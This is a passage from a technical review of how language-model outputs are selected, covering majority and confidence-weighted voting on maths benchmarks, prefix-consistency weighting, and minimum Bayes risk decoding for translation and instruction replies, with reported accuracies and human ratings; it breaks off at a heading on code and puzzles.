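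Across three models and three sets of mathematics questions, the method overrode the majority answer 168 times, correcting 78 wrong answers and replacing 35 correct answers with wrong ones. The net gain was 43 correct answers in 6,267 cases, or 0.7 percentage points. Most of the added evidence comes from further votes under new prompts rather than verdicts on finished solutions. More ordinary votes would probably not have worked as well. On GSM8K, increasing the pool from 24 to 56 ordinary solutions left Llama's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered that of the other two models. Restating the question may help because the model then reads it differently and is less likely to repeat a misreading that ordinary samples share.

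The hypothesis checks helped only when combined with the vote. When Cai and colleagues used the checks in place of Qwen3-4B's majority vote on GSM8K, they corrected six wrong answers but lost 176 correct ones. When they added the checks to the original votes and the restated solutions, they corrected nine wrong answers and lost five correct ones.

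## Votes weighted by the model's own confidence

A model's confidence can also be used to weight votes instead of replacing the vote. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each sample's vote by the model's confidence in it. Equal weights would give the ordinary majority vote over the same samples, so any difference in accuracy comes from the confidence scores.

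### How the weights work

If $a_i$ is the final answer of sample i and $c_i$ is the model's confidence in that sample, the weights and the winning answer for m samples are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{c_j/T}},\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[a_i=a]\,w_i$$

The temperature T, which is separate from the sampling temperature, sets how much differences in confidence matter. When T is very high, all the weights are nearly equal and the method returns the plain majority answer. As T approaches zero, the most confident sample gets almost all the weight, and the number of votes for each answer stops mattering.

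Suppose three samples give answer A with a confidence of 0.80 each, and two give answer B with 0.95 each. At T = 1, A wins with 56% of the weight, slightly less than its 60% of the votes. At T = 0.1, B wins with 75% of the weight. The winner changes at T = 0.37, where B's higher confidence offsets A's extra vote.

The denominator is the same for every sample, so it does not affect which answer wins. Raising all the confidence scores for a question by the same amount also changes nothing, because the method uses only differences in confidence between samples for the same question.

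Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence signals. For the first three, the program added a short sentence after each solution that prompted the model to rate its confidence. The first signal is a rating of either 0 or 1, and the second is a rating from 0 to 100. The third, called P(True), is the probability the model gave to writing 1. The fourth, response probability, is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the solution.

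A rating takes about 20 tokens of prompt and one generated token, while a solution usually takes hundreds. With the same number of samples, the two votes therefore use almost the same amount of compute.

### What the confidence scores add

The researchers tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and the French company Mistral. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks). Each model answered about 17,000 questions 30 times, and the researchers repeatedly drew smaller pools from each question's 30 answers.

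The table shows averages over all models and datasets. The second column gives the number of plain votes needed to match ten weighted ones, and the others give the accuracy gain over a plain vote with the same number of samples.

| Confidence signal | Plain votes matching ten weighted votes | Gain, 5 samples | Gain, 10 samples | Gain, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | – |
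| Rating from 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Response probability | 14.6 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

These gains are relative, so 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70.0% to about 70.8%. The saving in samples looks more impressive because plain voting improves slowly once its accuracy has nearly levelled off, so matching even a small gain can take many extra samples. The figure of 18.6 is an underestimate, because the researchers counted 31 whenever 30 plain votes were not enough to match the weighted ones.

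Breaking ties accounts for much of the gain. A variant that used P(True) only when the plain vote tied gained 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten. This gain must have come from the confidence scores, since a tied count gives no reason to prefer either answer. Using the scores in votes without a tie as well added only another 0.3% or 0.4%.

Using confidence alone, by returning the sample with the highest P(True), was less accurate than the plain vote by 1.9% with five samples and 4.5% with ten. With ten samples, it was about as accurate as a plain vote over 5.4 samples. It was still more accurate than picking a sample at random, so the scores contain some information about which answers are right.

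*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) suggests why the same scores help in a vote. A method that picks one solution doesn't benefit from agreement among the correct ones, and a single wrong solution with an unusually high score can decide the result. In a weighted vote, one such solution rarely outweighs several that agree.

The researchers chose the temperature T for each model and signal using the correct answers to 10% of the questions, searching values from 0.0001 to 10,000. P(True) required low values because its scores for different solutions were close together. Very high temperatures make the weighted vote nearly the same as the plain vote, so including them in the search means a useless signal would show almost no gain rather than a loss. Using P(True) directly as the weight, without a temperature, still gained 0.8% with ten samples and 0.4% with thirty.

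Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that a suitable temperature can turn small differences in confidence into large differences in weight. They say the weighted vote can then use information that earlier attempts, such as Wang and colleagues' with PaLM-540B, did not use.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Good calibration does not make the scores useful for choosing between answers to the same question.

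In an example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated. They also separate correct from incorrect answers well across a set with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, where a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time and most of the other pairs are ties. But all answers to any one question have the same score, so weighting the votes doesn't change the result.

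The researchers therefore measured within-question discrimination (WQD). Let $R_q^+$ be the correct outputs for question q and $R_q^-$ the incorrect ones. For a confidence signal c,

$$\text{WQD}(c)=\frac{\sum_q\sum_{y\in R_q^+}\sum_{y'\in R_q^-}\mathbf 1[c(y)>c(y')]}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

This measure is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect output to the same question, in which the correct output has the higher score. Ranking error instead counts the pairs in which the incorrect output scores higher. Questions with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs count the most because they contribute the most pairs. With 30 samples, a question with 15 correct outputs contributes 225 pairs, and one with a single correct output contributes 29.

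P(True) scored 62.3%, response probability 59.0%, the rating from 0 to 100 56.1%, and the rating of 0 or 1 52.2%. The formula gives ties no credit, but the last figure probably gives them half credit, because ratings of only 0 or 1 must tie often and uncredited ties would lower the score. The four methods rank in the same order by their gains from weighted voting. Calibration does not predict this order, because the rating of 0 or 1 had the smallest calibration error of the four but was the least useful signal.

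For P(True), discrimination ranged from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on BIG-Bench Hard to 81.4% for Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Larger models did not reliably do better, and Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model scored below its 22-billion-parameter model on all four datasets.

A small study suggests that the scores respond to signs of poor reasoning. Two doctoral students looked for such signs in 90 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, without seeing the model's confidence or the correct answers. They found them in 67% of the solutions with low relative confidence and 33% of those with high relative confidence. Solutions that reached an answer outside the list of options, or left out a necessary calculation, were much more common in the low-confidence group. The problem is stated in the text of some of these solutions, so the model may only need to detect what it has already written.

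### When confidence repeats the count

A model can score above 50% on within-question discrimination without being able to judge its answers. Suppose its confidence in an answer equals how often it gives that answer. On one question, 20 of 30 samples give the correct answer and the other ten all give the same wrong one. On another, only five are correct and 25 share a wrong answer. This confidence ranks the correct answer higher in all 200 pairs from the first question and in none of the 125 from the second, so its discrimination is 61.5%. Yet weighting votes by it would never change the result, because the most common answer also has the highest weight.

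With few samples, weighting votes by P(True) can beat the plain vote even if P(True) only reflects how often the model produces each answer. Five samples give only a rough estimate of that frequency. If P(True) contained a better estimate, weighting by it would move the result closer to that of a very large vote, without the model judging which answer is correct.

That kind of gain should disappear as more samples make the plain vote stable. The gain from P(True) fell from 1.6% with five samples to 1.1% with ten, but it was still 0.9% with thirty. With Gemma2-9B on MATH, a weighted vote over eight samples was more accurate than a plain vote over thirty. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the model's judgment, although thirty samples are too few to rule out the other explanation on questions where two answers are almost equally common.

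### Whether a token probability is a verdict

P(True) and response probability are both calculated from token probabilities, but only P(True) is the model's assessment of a solution. The model reads the finished solution and assigns a probability to the statement that it is correct. Response probability measures how likely the model was to generate that solution.

A result from Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, makes the difference clearer. They show that weighting votes by a score estimates the result of a plain vote over samples from another distribution, in which the probability of each output is multiplied by its score. If the score is the output's own probability $\pi$ raised to a power β, the total weight of answer a is, on average, proportional to

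$$\sum_z \pi(z,a\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

where z is a reasoning trace. A plain vote corresponds to β = 0. A higher β favours answers that the model reaches through a few very probable solutions over answers it reaches through many less probable ones. This can change the winner, but all the information still comes from the distribution that produced the samples.

Response probability can therefore help even though it is not a judgment of correctness. In the main comparison, it gained 0.8% with ten samples, against 1.1% for P(True), so asking the model whether an answer was correct improved little on the probability already available. The researchers did not combine the two signals, which would have shown how much they overlap.

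Response probability is also unreliable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that a higher probability for the final answer predicted correctness when a model answered without reasoning, but predicted error when the same model reasoned first. Cheng and colleagues found that average token probability was of little use for ranking a base model's solutions and almost no use for ranking those of its chat version, which may write wrong solutions as fluently as right ones.

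*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) looks more closely at the answer token. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised the chance of a correct answer on a few questions by as much as 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

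Using the vote only when it is reliable could avoid many of these losses. Bahuguna first tried to judge its reliability from the average uncertainty of all the tokens in a solution, but this gave almost no improvement. A solution had about 600 tokens and only one of them was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then compared the probability Qwen gave the option letter it wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even among samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median ratio was more than 700 million to one. The reasoning had apparently settled the answer before the model wrote the letter, so the letter's probability showed little about whether the reasoning was sound.

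Across all questions, the preference exceeded about 22,000 to one for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. This difference disappeared within questions, where the share was 1.4 points lower for correct samples, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.2. The example of the easy and hard questions shows the same pattern. Bahuguna did not test a vote weighted by this signal, and the signal might still be useful in a more complex rule.

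### Later tests of weighted votes

Cheng and colleagues report much larger gains than Taubenfeld and colleagues, though only part of these gains can count as self-scoring. They used the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, with 100 solutions per problem. A plain vote was right on 69.8% of problems. Weighting the votes by a model's verdicts raised this to about 75% with the base model as judge and about 87% with the chat model.

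The paper's general description says that each model judged its own solutions, but according to the appendix, both models judged the same pool of solutions to weight the votes. That pool almost certainly came from the base model. The chat model gets 80.1% right with a single sample, so a vote over 100 of its solutions should score higher than 69.8%. That score is consistent with the base model's single-sample accuracy of 48.8%. If so, the rise to 75% is a gain from self-scoring, while the rise to 87% comes from having the chat model, which had further training, judge the base model's solutions.

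A gain of five or six points from the base model's own verdicts is still large. Some of it may come from checks that are simpler than judging the mathematics, because the prompt also told the model to reject solutions that repeated themselves or had a badly formatted final answer.

The same small model gave a very different result on MMLU-Pro. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) divided 128 samples per question into 16 groups of eight and compared P(True) with whether each group's answer was correct. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, below the overall rate of 35.4%. The samples came from the chat version at a high sampling temperature of 1.5, which may have made the verdicts worse. The comparison also pools all questions, so it doesn't directly measure whether P(True) can be used to choose between answers to one question.

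Training a model to state its confidence does not guarantee a large gain either. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model trained this way answered trivia questions 16 times each. The plain vote scored 78.6%, choosing the most confident answer scored 77.8%, and the weighted vote scored 79.1%. At least one sample was correct on 87.2% of the questions, so weighting achieved about a twentieth of the possible improvement over the plain vote.

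In the broadest test, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared weighted and plain votes across 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model. No weighted vote significantly beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The two votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which implies an average gain of between 0.2 and 0.8 points. A gain that small is hard to detect in any one combination. Taubenfeld and colleagues could detect a gain of about 1% because they pooled roughly 150,000 results.

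### Testing an answer by regenerating it

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) weight votes by cutting each solution off after three-quarters of its length and having the model write the rest again. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, down to one-eighth in the strongest version. The method doesn't ask the model for a rating or use its token probabilities.

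This works because correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to reappear. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reproduced correct answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time. All five reasoning models reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones on all four sets of mathematics and science questions.

The method can find a correct answer that the plain vote would miss. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability π. Let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the chances that a correct and a wrong answer reappear. When the original and regenerated answers differ, both answers get the same weight and the pair has no effect on the result. With enough samples, the correct answer therefore wins if $\pi r_C>(1-\pi)r_W$, or

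$$\pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

With rates of 66% and 22%, the correct answer needs a probability of only 25% to win the weighted vote, compared with more than 50% to win a plain vote. This calculation overstates the benefit on difficult questions, where correct answers reappeared less often than average.

Iwase and colleagues also measured how well each signal separated correct from incorrect samples within a question, on a scale where 50% is chance. Prefix consistency averaged about 69% across the 20 combinations of model and question set, and P(True) averaged about 57%. For Mistral's Ministral3-14B, P(True) was below chance on all four sets, and weighting votes by it often lowered accuracy.

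The next table compares votes on the science questions at a budget of one million generated tokens per question, including tokens used for regeneration. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last column uses the strongest version of the weights.

| Model | Plain vote | Weighted by P(True) | Weighted by prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.5 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 46.8 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
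| Ministral3-14B | 14.1 | 14.3 | 17.4 |

Self-reported confidence did better in some cases. On problems from a 2025 contest at Brown University, weighting votes by a confidence rating of 0 or 1 brought GPT-OSS-20B to 95.1%, compared with 93.1% for prefix consistency and 92.2% for the plain vote. But the contest has only 30 problems, so both gaps amount to less than one problem.

Prefix consistency is a consensus method because it depends only on whether outputs agree. Its success shows that a method can beat the majority vote without the model judging its own answers, since how stable an answer is when the model continues from the same reasoning gives some information about whether it is correct. The model may still be judging its work within the solutions. Reasoning models often check their work near the end, and redoing the last quarter gives them another chance to notice a mistake. Iwase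 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Sakai and colleagues also beat a majority vote without using verdicts. Each of their 16 groups keeps more of its vote when its eight samples agree, and the rest goes to groups with similar reasoning. This method scored 42.2% on MMLU-Pro, against 40.7% for the majority vote. However, their majority vote counts only the leading answer in each group and treats ties as wrong. A group split five to three counts as much as a unanimous one, although a direct vote over all 128 samples would distinguish them. Some of the 1.5-point gain may therefore come from recovering information that the grouped vote discarded.

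## Translation and open-ended answers, where outputs rarely match exactly

Voting, weighted or unweighted, requires final answers that can be counted. Translations and advice don't have such answers, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead selects the output that is most similar, on average, to the others.

### Agreement between three translations

The German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen" means that an outbreak was predictable, but "mit Ansage" is literally "with announcement". Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) report in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that their translation model chose the literal wording, while two professional translators wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably" and happened "on cue".

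Suppose a model produces the literal translation and two others. A simple utility metric is the word overlap between two translations, which is twice the number of words they share divided by the total number of words in both.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The outbreak came with announcement. | – | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B: The outbreak came with an announcement. | 0.91 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
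| C: The outbreak came as no surprise. | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | 0.52 |

A and B share five words and have eleven words in total, so their similarity is 10/11, or 0.91. The table leaves out each candidate's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and cannot change the order. MBR decoding returns A, which is wrong, even though C has the right meaning. The two literal translations raise each other's scores, just as a popular wrong answer wins a majority vote.

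Many utility metrics do more than count shared words, which takes no judgment. BLEURT, for example, is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is by comparing it with a human translation (the reference). In MBR decoding, the model's other outputs replace the reference. A metric like BLEURT can give a clumsy sentence a low score whatever the sentence is compared with.

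A simplified formula shows what this does to the consensus. Suppose the metric adds a similarity s between two outputs to a quality score q for the candidate alone. The average that MBR decoding maximises is then

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}u(y_i,y_j)=q(y_i)+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(y_i,y_j)$$

Only agreement matters if q is the same for every candidate, and the rule becomes best-of-N selection by verdict if s is always zero. A learned metric lies in between. In the example, if the metric gave C an extra 0.3 for being natural English, C's average would rise to 0.82 and the rule would select it. A gain from MBR decoding with a learned metric therefore doesn't come purely from agreement. Real metrics don't split neatly into two parts, so researchers usually estimate the effect of agreement alone by rerunning MBR decoding with word overlap as the metric.

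### Consensus against verdicts in translation

Freitag and colleagues ran that comparison with a conventional translation model of 375 million parameters. They sampled 1,000 translations of each English sentence in a set of news texts, and MBR decoding picked one using five metrics. Professional translators marked the errors in the German output. A major error counted 5 points and most minor errors 1, so lower scores are better. The baseline was beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and returns one of the most probable complete ones.

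| Method | What the metric compares | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | Word sequences | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | Character sequences | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | Word meanings, by a neural network | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | Learned from human ratings | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | Learned from human ratings | 1.66 |

Only the two gains with BLEURT were statistically significant. The three overlap metrics gave one small improvement and two losses, so agreement alone added little or nothing to beam search.

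Choosing with BLEU would probably have improved much more on a random pick than on beam search. Overlap metrics such as BLEU favour the most common wording, which beam search already returns. The translations chosen with BLEU were very similar to those from beam search and about as probable under the model. A random sample from this model was often worse. When Freitag and colleagues ranked the 1,000 samples by their BLEURT score against a human translation, the beam search output typically came 181st, while a random pick would come about 500th. MBR decoding with BLEURT typically picked the 8th, but this overstates its advantage because BLEURT was used for both choosing and ranking.

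The pool also worked well as a substitute for a human reference. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of each sentence. When they used the first to pick the sample with the highest BLEURT score, the pick scored 0.774 against the second. MBR decoding, which used neither translation to choose a sample, scored 0.789 against the second. A single human translation reflects one person's choice of words, and averaging over 1,000 samples smooths out such choices.

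Consensus depends on having reasonably good candidates to choose from. With a translation model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the average human rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The alternative to consensus in translation is quality estimation, in which a trained metric scores a translation against its source sentence, without a reference translation. Choosing the candidate with the highest score is called reranking. Reranking needs one score per candidate, while MBR decoding compares every pair, which takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 samples.

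Reranking did worse than both beam search and MBR decoding in this experiment. On the same scale from 0 to 6, human raters gave beam search 4.47, MBR decoding with BLEURT 4.67, and reranking with two leading quality-estimation metrics 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations that reranking chose had serious errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. One bad translation with a mistakenly high score is enough to cause this. MBR decoding penalises such a translation because it is unlike the others, and Freitag and colleagues call this a safety mechanism.

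In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in four other tests and also found a way to avoid it. Human raters scored the translations from 1 to 5.

| Method | English–German news | English–Russian news | English–German talks | English–French talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking, one metric | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
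| Reranking, tuned mix of metrics | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

COMET, like BLEURT, is a metric trained on human ratings. The single metric in the second row is a version of COMET that works without a reference translation. Reranking with it lowered the human rating in all four tests but raised the ordinary COMET score each time. Professional annotators who inspected the Russian news translations more closely found 80 critical errors after this reranking, 49 after beam search and 40 after MBR decoding.

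The tuned version combined four quality-estimation metrics with the translation model's own probability, using weights that Fernandes and colleagues chose on separate texts with human translations. It matched or beat MBR decoding in three of the four tests and was 0.01 behind in the other, so selecting translations by quality scores can work as well as consensus when the scores come from more than one metric. But all four metrics are trained verifiers, so the results don't show how well the translation model can judge its own output.

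### A translation model that grades itself

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained a model to grade its own translations. They used MetricX-QE, a quality-estimation metric, to grade each of 296 million English–German sentence pairs from 0 to 9. They then trained the model to write the grade after the translation, which it also did when translating new sentences.

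On a public test set, the model's grades had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of individual translations, compared with 0.21 for the probability the model gave to a translation and 0.63 for MetricX-QE. The model was particularly good at detecting its own bad translations.

Yet choosing translations by these grades did not help. The model wrote 1,024 translations of each sentence, and the program returned the one with the highest grade, using the probability of the grade to break ties. Professional translators found more errors in the chosen translations than in ordinary output from a model trained without grades.

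| Method | Human error score (lower is better) | COMET score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 1.81 | 85.8 |
| Best of 1,024 by the model's own grade | 2.07 | 86.5 |
| Best of 1,024 by MetricX-QE | 1.50 | 86.9 |
| MBR with BLEURT, 50 samples | 1.41 | 86.8 |
| Own grade picks 50 of 1,024, then MBR | 1.45 | 87.5 |
| Prompt asks for the top grade, one output | 1.43 | 87.1 |

The rise from 1.81 to 2.07 could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Picking the best of 1,024 translations is hard for a grader with a correlation of 0.41, because the one it picks is likely to be one it overrates. MetricX-QE, which produced the grades that the model learned from, did better at the same task, so the model had learned only part of that metric's ability.

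Narrowing the pool to the 50 best-graded translations before MBR decoding is less demanding, since the grade only has to remove poor candidates. Even so, the human error score was no better than with 50 ungraded samples. The COMET score improved, and the gain was larger with very small pools. MBR decoding scored 87.0 with five pre-selected candidates, compared with 85.7 with five ungraded ones. Human raters did not evaluate the five-candidate results.

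The last row of the table comes from a variant in which the grade precedes the translation. Tomani and colleagues attached the grades to the source sentences during training, then attached a 9 to every sentence to be translated. A single output from this model had a much lower error score than the self-graded best of 1,024 outputs. The grades were more useful for improving the model's typical output than for choosing among its outputs.

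In both variants, the ability to tell good translations from bad came from training on millions of labels. The experiment therefore does not measure how well an ordinary translation model can tell them apart without that training, though such a model would probably do no better.

### When the selecting metric resembles the evaluating one

The self-graded translations scored higher on COMET but lower with human raters, as did the reranked translations in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. Any method that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates will partly favor those that the metric overrates. If researchers then evaluate the result with the same metric, its errors count as improvements. They often try to avoid this by evaluating with a different metric.

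Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that that precaution does not work. They generated 128 translations of each passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By the raters' markings, translations chosen with a single learned metric, through MBR decoding or reranking, were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. For some combinations of metric and language pair, they were significantly worse, even though other learned metrics scored them as significantly better.

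One likely reason is that learned metrics have similar training data, so they make similar mistakes. In one example, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and in the Chinese text the seller replies "not yet" and says it could be sent in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either of two learned metrics chose an English version in which the seller didn't have the item in stock. Both metrics scored this version higher than the greedy translation, but human raters gave it 11 error points and the greedy translation 1.

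Kovacs and colleagues suggest that consensus may contribute to such errors. One of the two metrics compares each candidate only with the other candidates, not with the Chinese text, so it can give a high score to a fluent mistake that many samples share.

These findings contradict the earlier studies in which human raters preferred MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think the results differ because the models' translations are now more fluent. Conventional models often wrote awkward sentences, which learned metrics are good at filtering out. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and human raters preferred them to the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. MBR decoding could therefore improve fluency only a little, and the loss of accuracy outweighed that benefit.

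Combining metrics did help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in greedy ones. The most successful combination included quality estimation, learned comparisons and word overlap, so its gain comes from both verdicts and agreement, and the experiment does not separate their contributions.

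In *When is more search useful?* (October 2026), Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins examined how the benefit depends on the number of candidates. Three Qwen3 models and TowerPlus-2B, a small model specialised in translation, each generated 1,024 translations of English sentences into Spanish, German and Russian. MBR decoding used the COMET-22 metric, and reranking used a related quality-estimation metric.

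For TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest kept improving. For MBR decoding, disagreement in meaning among the existing candidates was the best sign that a sentence would benefit from more. If all the candidates mean the same thing, it matters little which one the program returns.

The gains were small and shrank as the models got better. Going from 8 candidates to 256 raised the COMET-22 score, which runs from about 0 to 1, by 0.02 to 0.04 for Qwen3-1.7B and by about 0.01 for Qwen3-8B. Reranking gained nearly as much as MBR decoding, even though MBR had the advantage of choosing outputs with COMET-22, the same metric used to evaluate them.

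Garcia Gilabert and colleagues acknowledged this problem and measured part of its effect. The model's uncertainty about a sentence had a correlation of 0.49 with the improvement from MBR decoding when COMET-22 was used both to choose and to evaluate translations, but 0.27 when a different metric was used to evaluate the same choices. The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the translations from these larger searches. Both selection methods also depend on outside metrics, so neither tests the models' own judgment.

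### One judge, used in two ways

Replies to general instructions vary even more than translations. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had five of Meta's Llama chat models write 30 replies to each instruction. A separate judge model, Prometheus-2-7B, then chose among them in two ways. In best-of-N selection, it scored each reply from 1 to 5 without a reference. In MBR decoding, it scored each reply against each of the other 29 as a reference, and those scores were averaged.

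The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each chosen reply with one from GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for reply length. Greedy decoding averaged 26.7% across the five models.

| How the program chose among 30 replies | Average gain over greedy decoding, in points |
|---|---|
| Longest reply | −3.51 |
| MBR, similarity of text embeddings | −1.42 |
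| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE) | 1.33 |
| MBR, similarity of words in context (BERTScore) | 1.50 |
| Judge scores each reply alone | 1.74 |
| MBR with the same judge | 3.62 |

Word overlap involves no judgment of quality, so its gain of 1.33 points estimates what agreement contributes alone, a little over a third of the 3.62 points from MBR decoding with the judge. The estimate depends on the metric, however. BERTScore gives a slightly larger gain, while the embeddings, which turn a whole reply into a list of numbers, give a loss. Wu and colleagues suspect that embeddings miss small differences between replies with similar meanings. The embeddings also tended to select longer replies, which the length correction penalises. A metric that recognised the same advice in different words might detect more agreement than any of these three.

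The judge's scores and word overlap, used separately, gained a total of 3.07 points, less than the judge gained through MBR decoding. Comparing replies therefore added something that neither the judge's separate scores nor word overlap supplied. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. A judge may assess a reply more accurately when it can compare it with another, even an imperfect one. Averaging may also cancel out the judge's individual mistakes.

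The second explanation has little to do with consensus, and the experiment's design makes it plausible. Best-of-N selection used 30 judgments per instruction, while MBR decoding used 870. When 30 replies are scored on a five-point scale, many of them will often tie for first place, but averages of 29 scores rarely tie. Having the judge score each reply 29 times without a reference would show how much of MBR decoding's advantage comes from repeated scoring.

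The evaluation carries the same risk as in translation, because one language model (Prometheus) chose the replies and another (GPT-4o) graded them. If both favor the same style, the gains from choosing with Prometheus are inflated. Word overlap doesn't have this bias, so the gap between its gain of 1.33 points and Prometheus's 3.62 is probably somewhat too large. A shared bias is less likely to explain why Prometheus did better through MBR decoding than by scoring each reply on its own, since Prometheus chose the replies in both cases. Wu and colleagues also ran a human study, which supported their automatic results.

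MBR decoding with the judge improved most kinds of replies, but helped more with writing than with mathematics and programming. With Llama-2-70B, the gain levelled off at about 20 candidates.

### Llama-3 models judging their own replies

Prometheus is a trained verifier, so its verdicts don't show whether a Llama model can judge its own replies. Wu and colleagues tested this in a further comparison on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10. They tried several judges, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B without any training for the role. In two cases, the judge was the same model that wrote the replies.

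| Model writing and judging | Greedy decoding | MBR, word overlap | Own scores | MBR, own judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.60 | 7.80 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.29 | 8.31 | 8.35 | 8.52 |

When each model chose replies by its own scores, its result improved by 0.06. Choosing by word overlap improved the smaller model's result by 0.09 and the larger model's by 0.02. Across 160 replies, 0.06 is about ten points in total, so a few different grades from GPT-4o could remove the gain or reverse the order of the two methods. These results give no clear evidence that choosing by either model's own scores works better than choosing by word overlap.

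The gains from MBR decoding with the model's own judgments are larger, at 0.26 and 0.23. They exceed the gains from word overlap by 0.17 and 0.21, which is the most that the model's judgment of quality could have added in this experiment. Some of this difference may come from better detection of agreement, because a language model can recognise that two replies give the same advice in different words better than a program that counts shared words. The model may also notice a mistake in one reply because another reply avoids it, which would be a judgment of quality. The scores do not show how much each of these contributed.

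Results with other judges suggest that the gain does not depend on a model judging its own replies. When Llama-3-8B judged the replies of Llama-3-70B, MBR decoding scored 8.47, or 0.18 above greedy decoding, close to the 0.23 gain when the larger model judged its own replies. For the replies of Llama-3-8B, scores were between 7.69 and 7.92 with all six judges, and 7.80 when the model judged itself.

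## Code and puzzles, where candidates are scored side by side

A model comparing several of its own replies may prefer one because that reply is better or because the others agree with it. These two reasons are easier to separate when the replies are programs. Two correct programs can share almost no text, so a selector that doesn't run them can't count matching answers. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) omits majority voting from its programming results for this reason. If a model picks better programs than a random draw would, the gain must come from its judgments of their quality, or from agreement it detects while reading several programs together.

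Blind guessing also matters less on programming problems than on puzzles with few possible answers, because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests. High coverage therefore mostly means that the model can write a working program.

### One, two or four candidates per call

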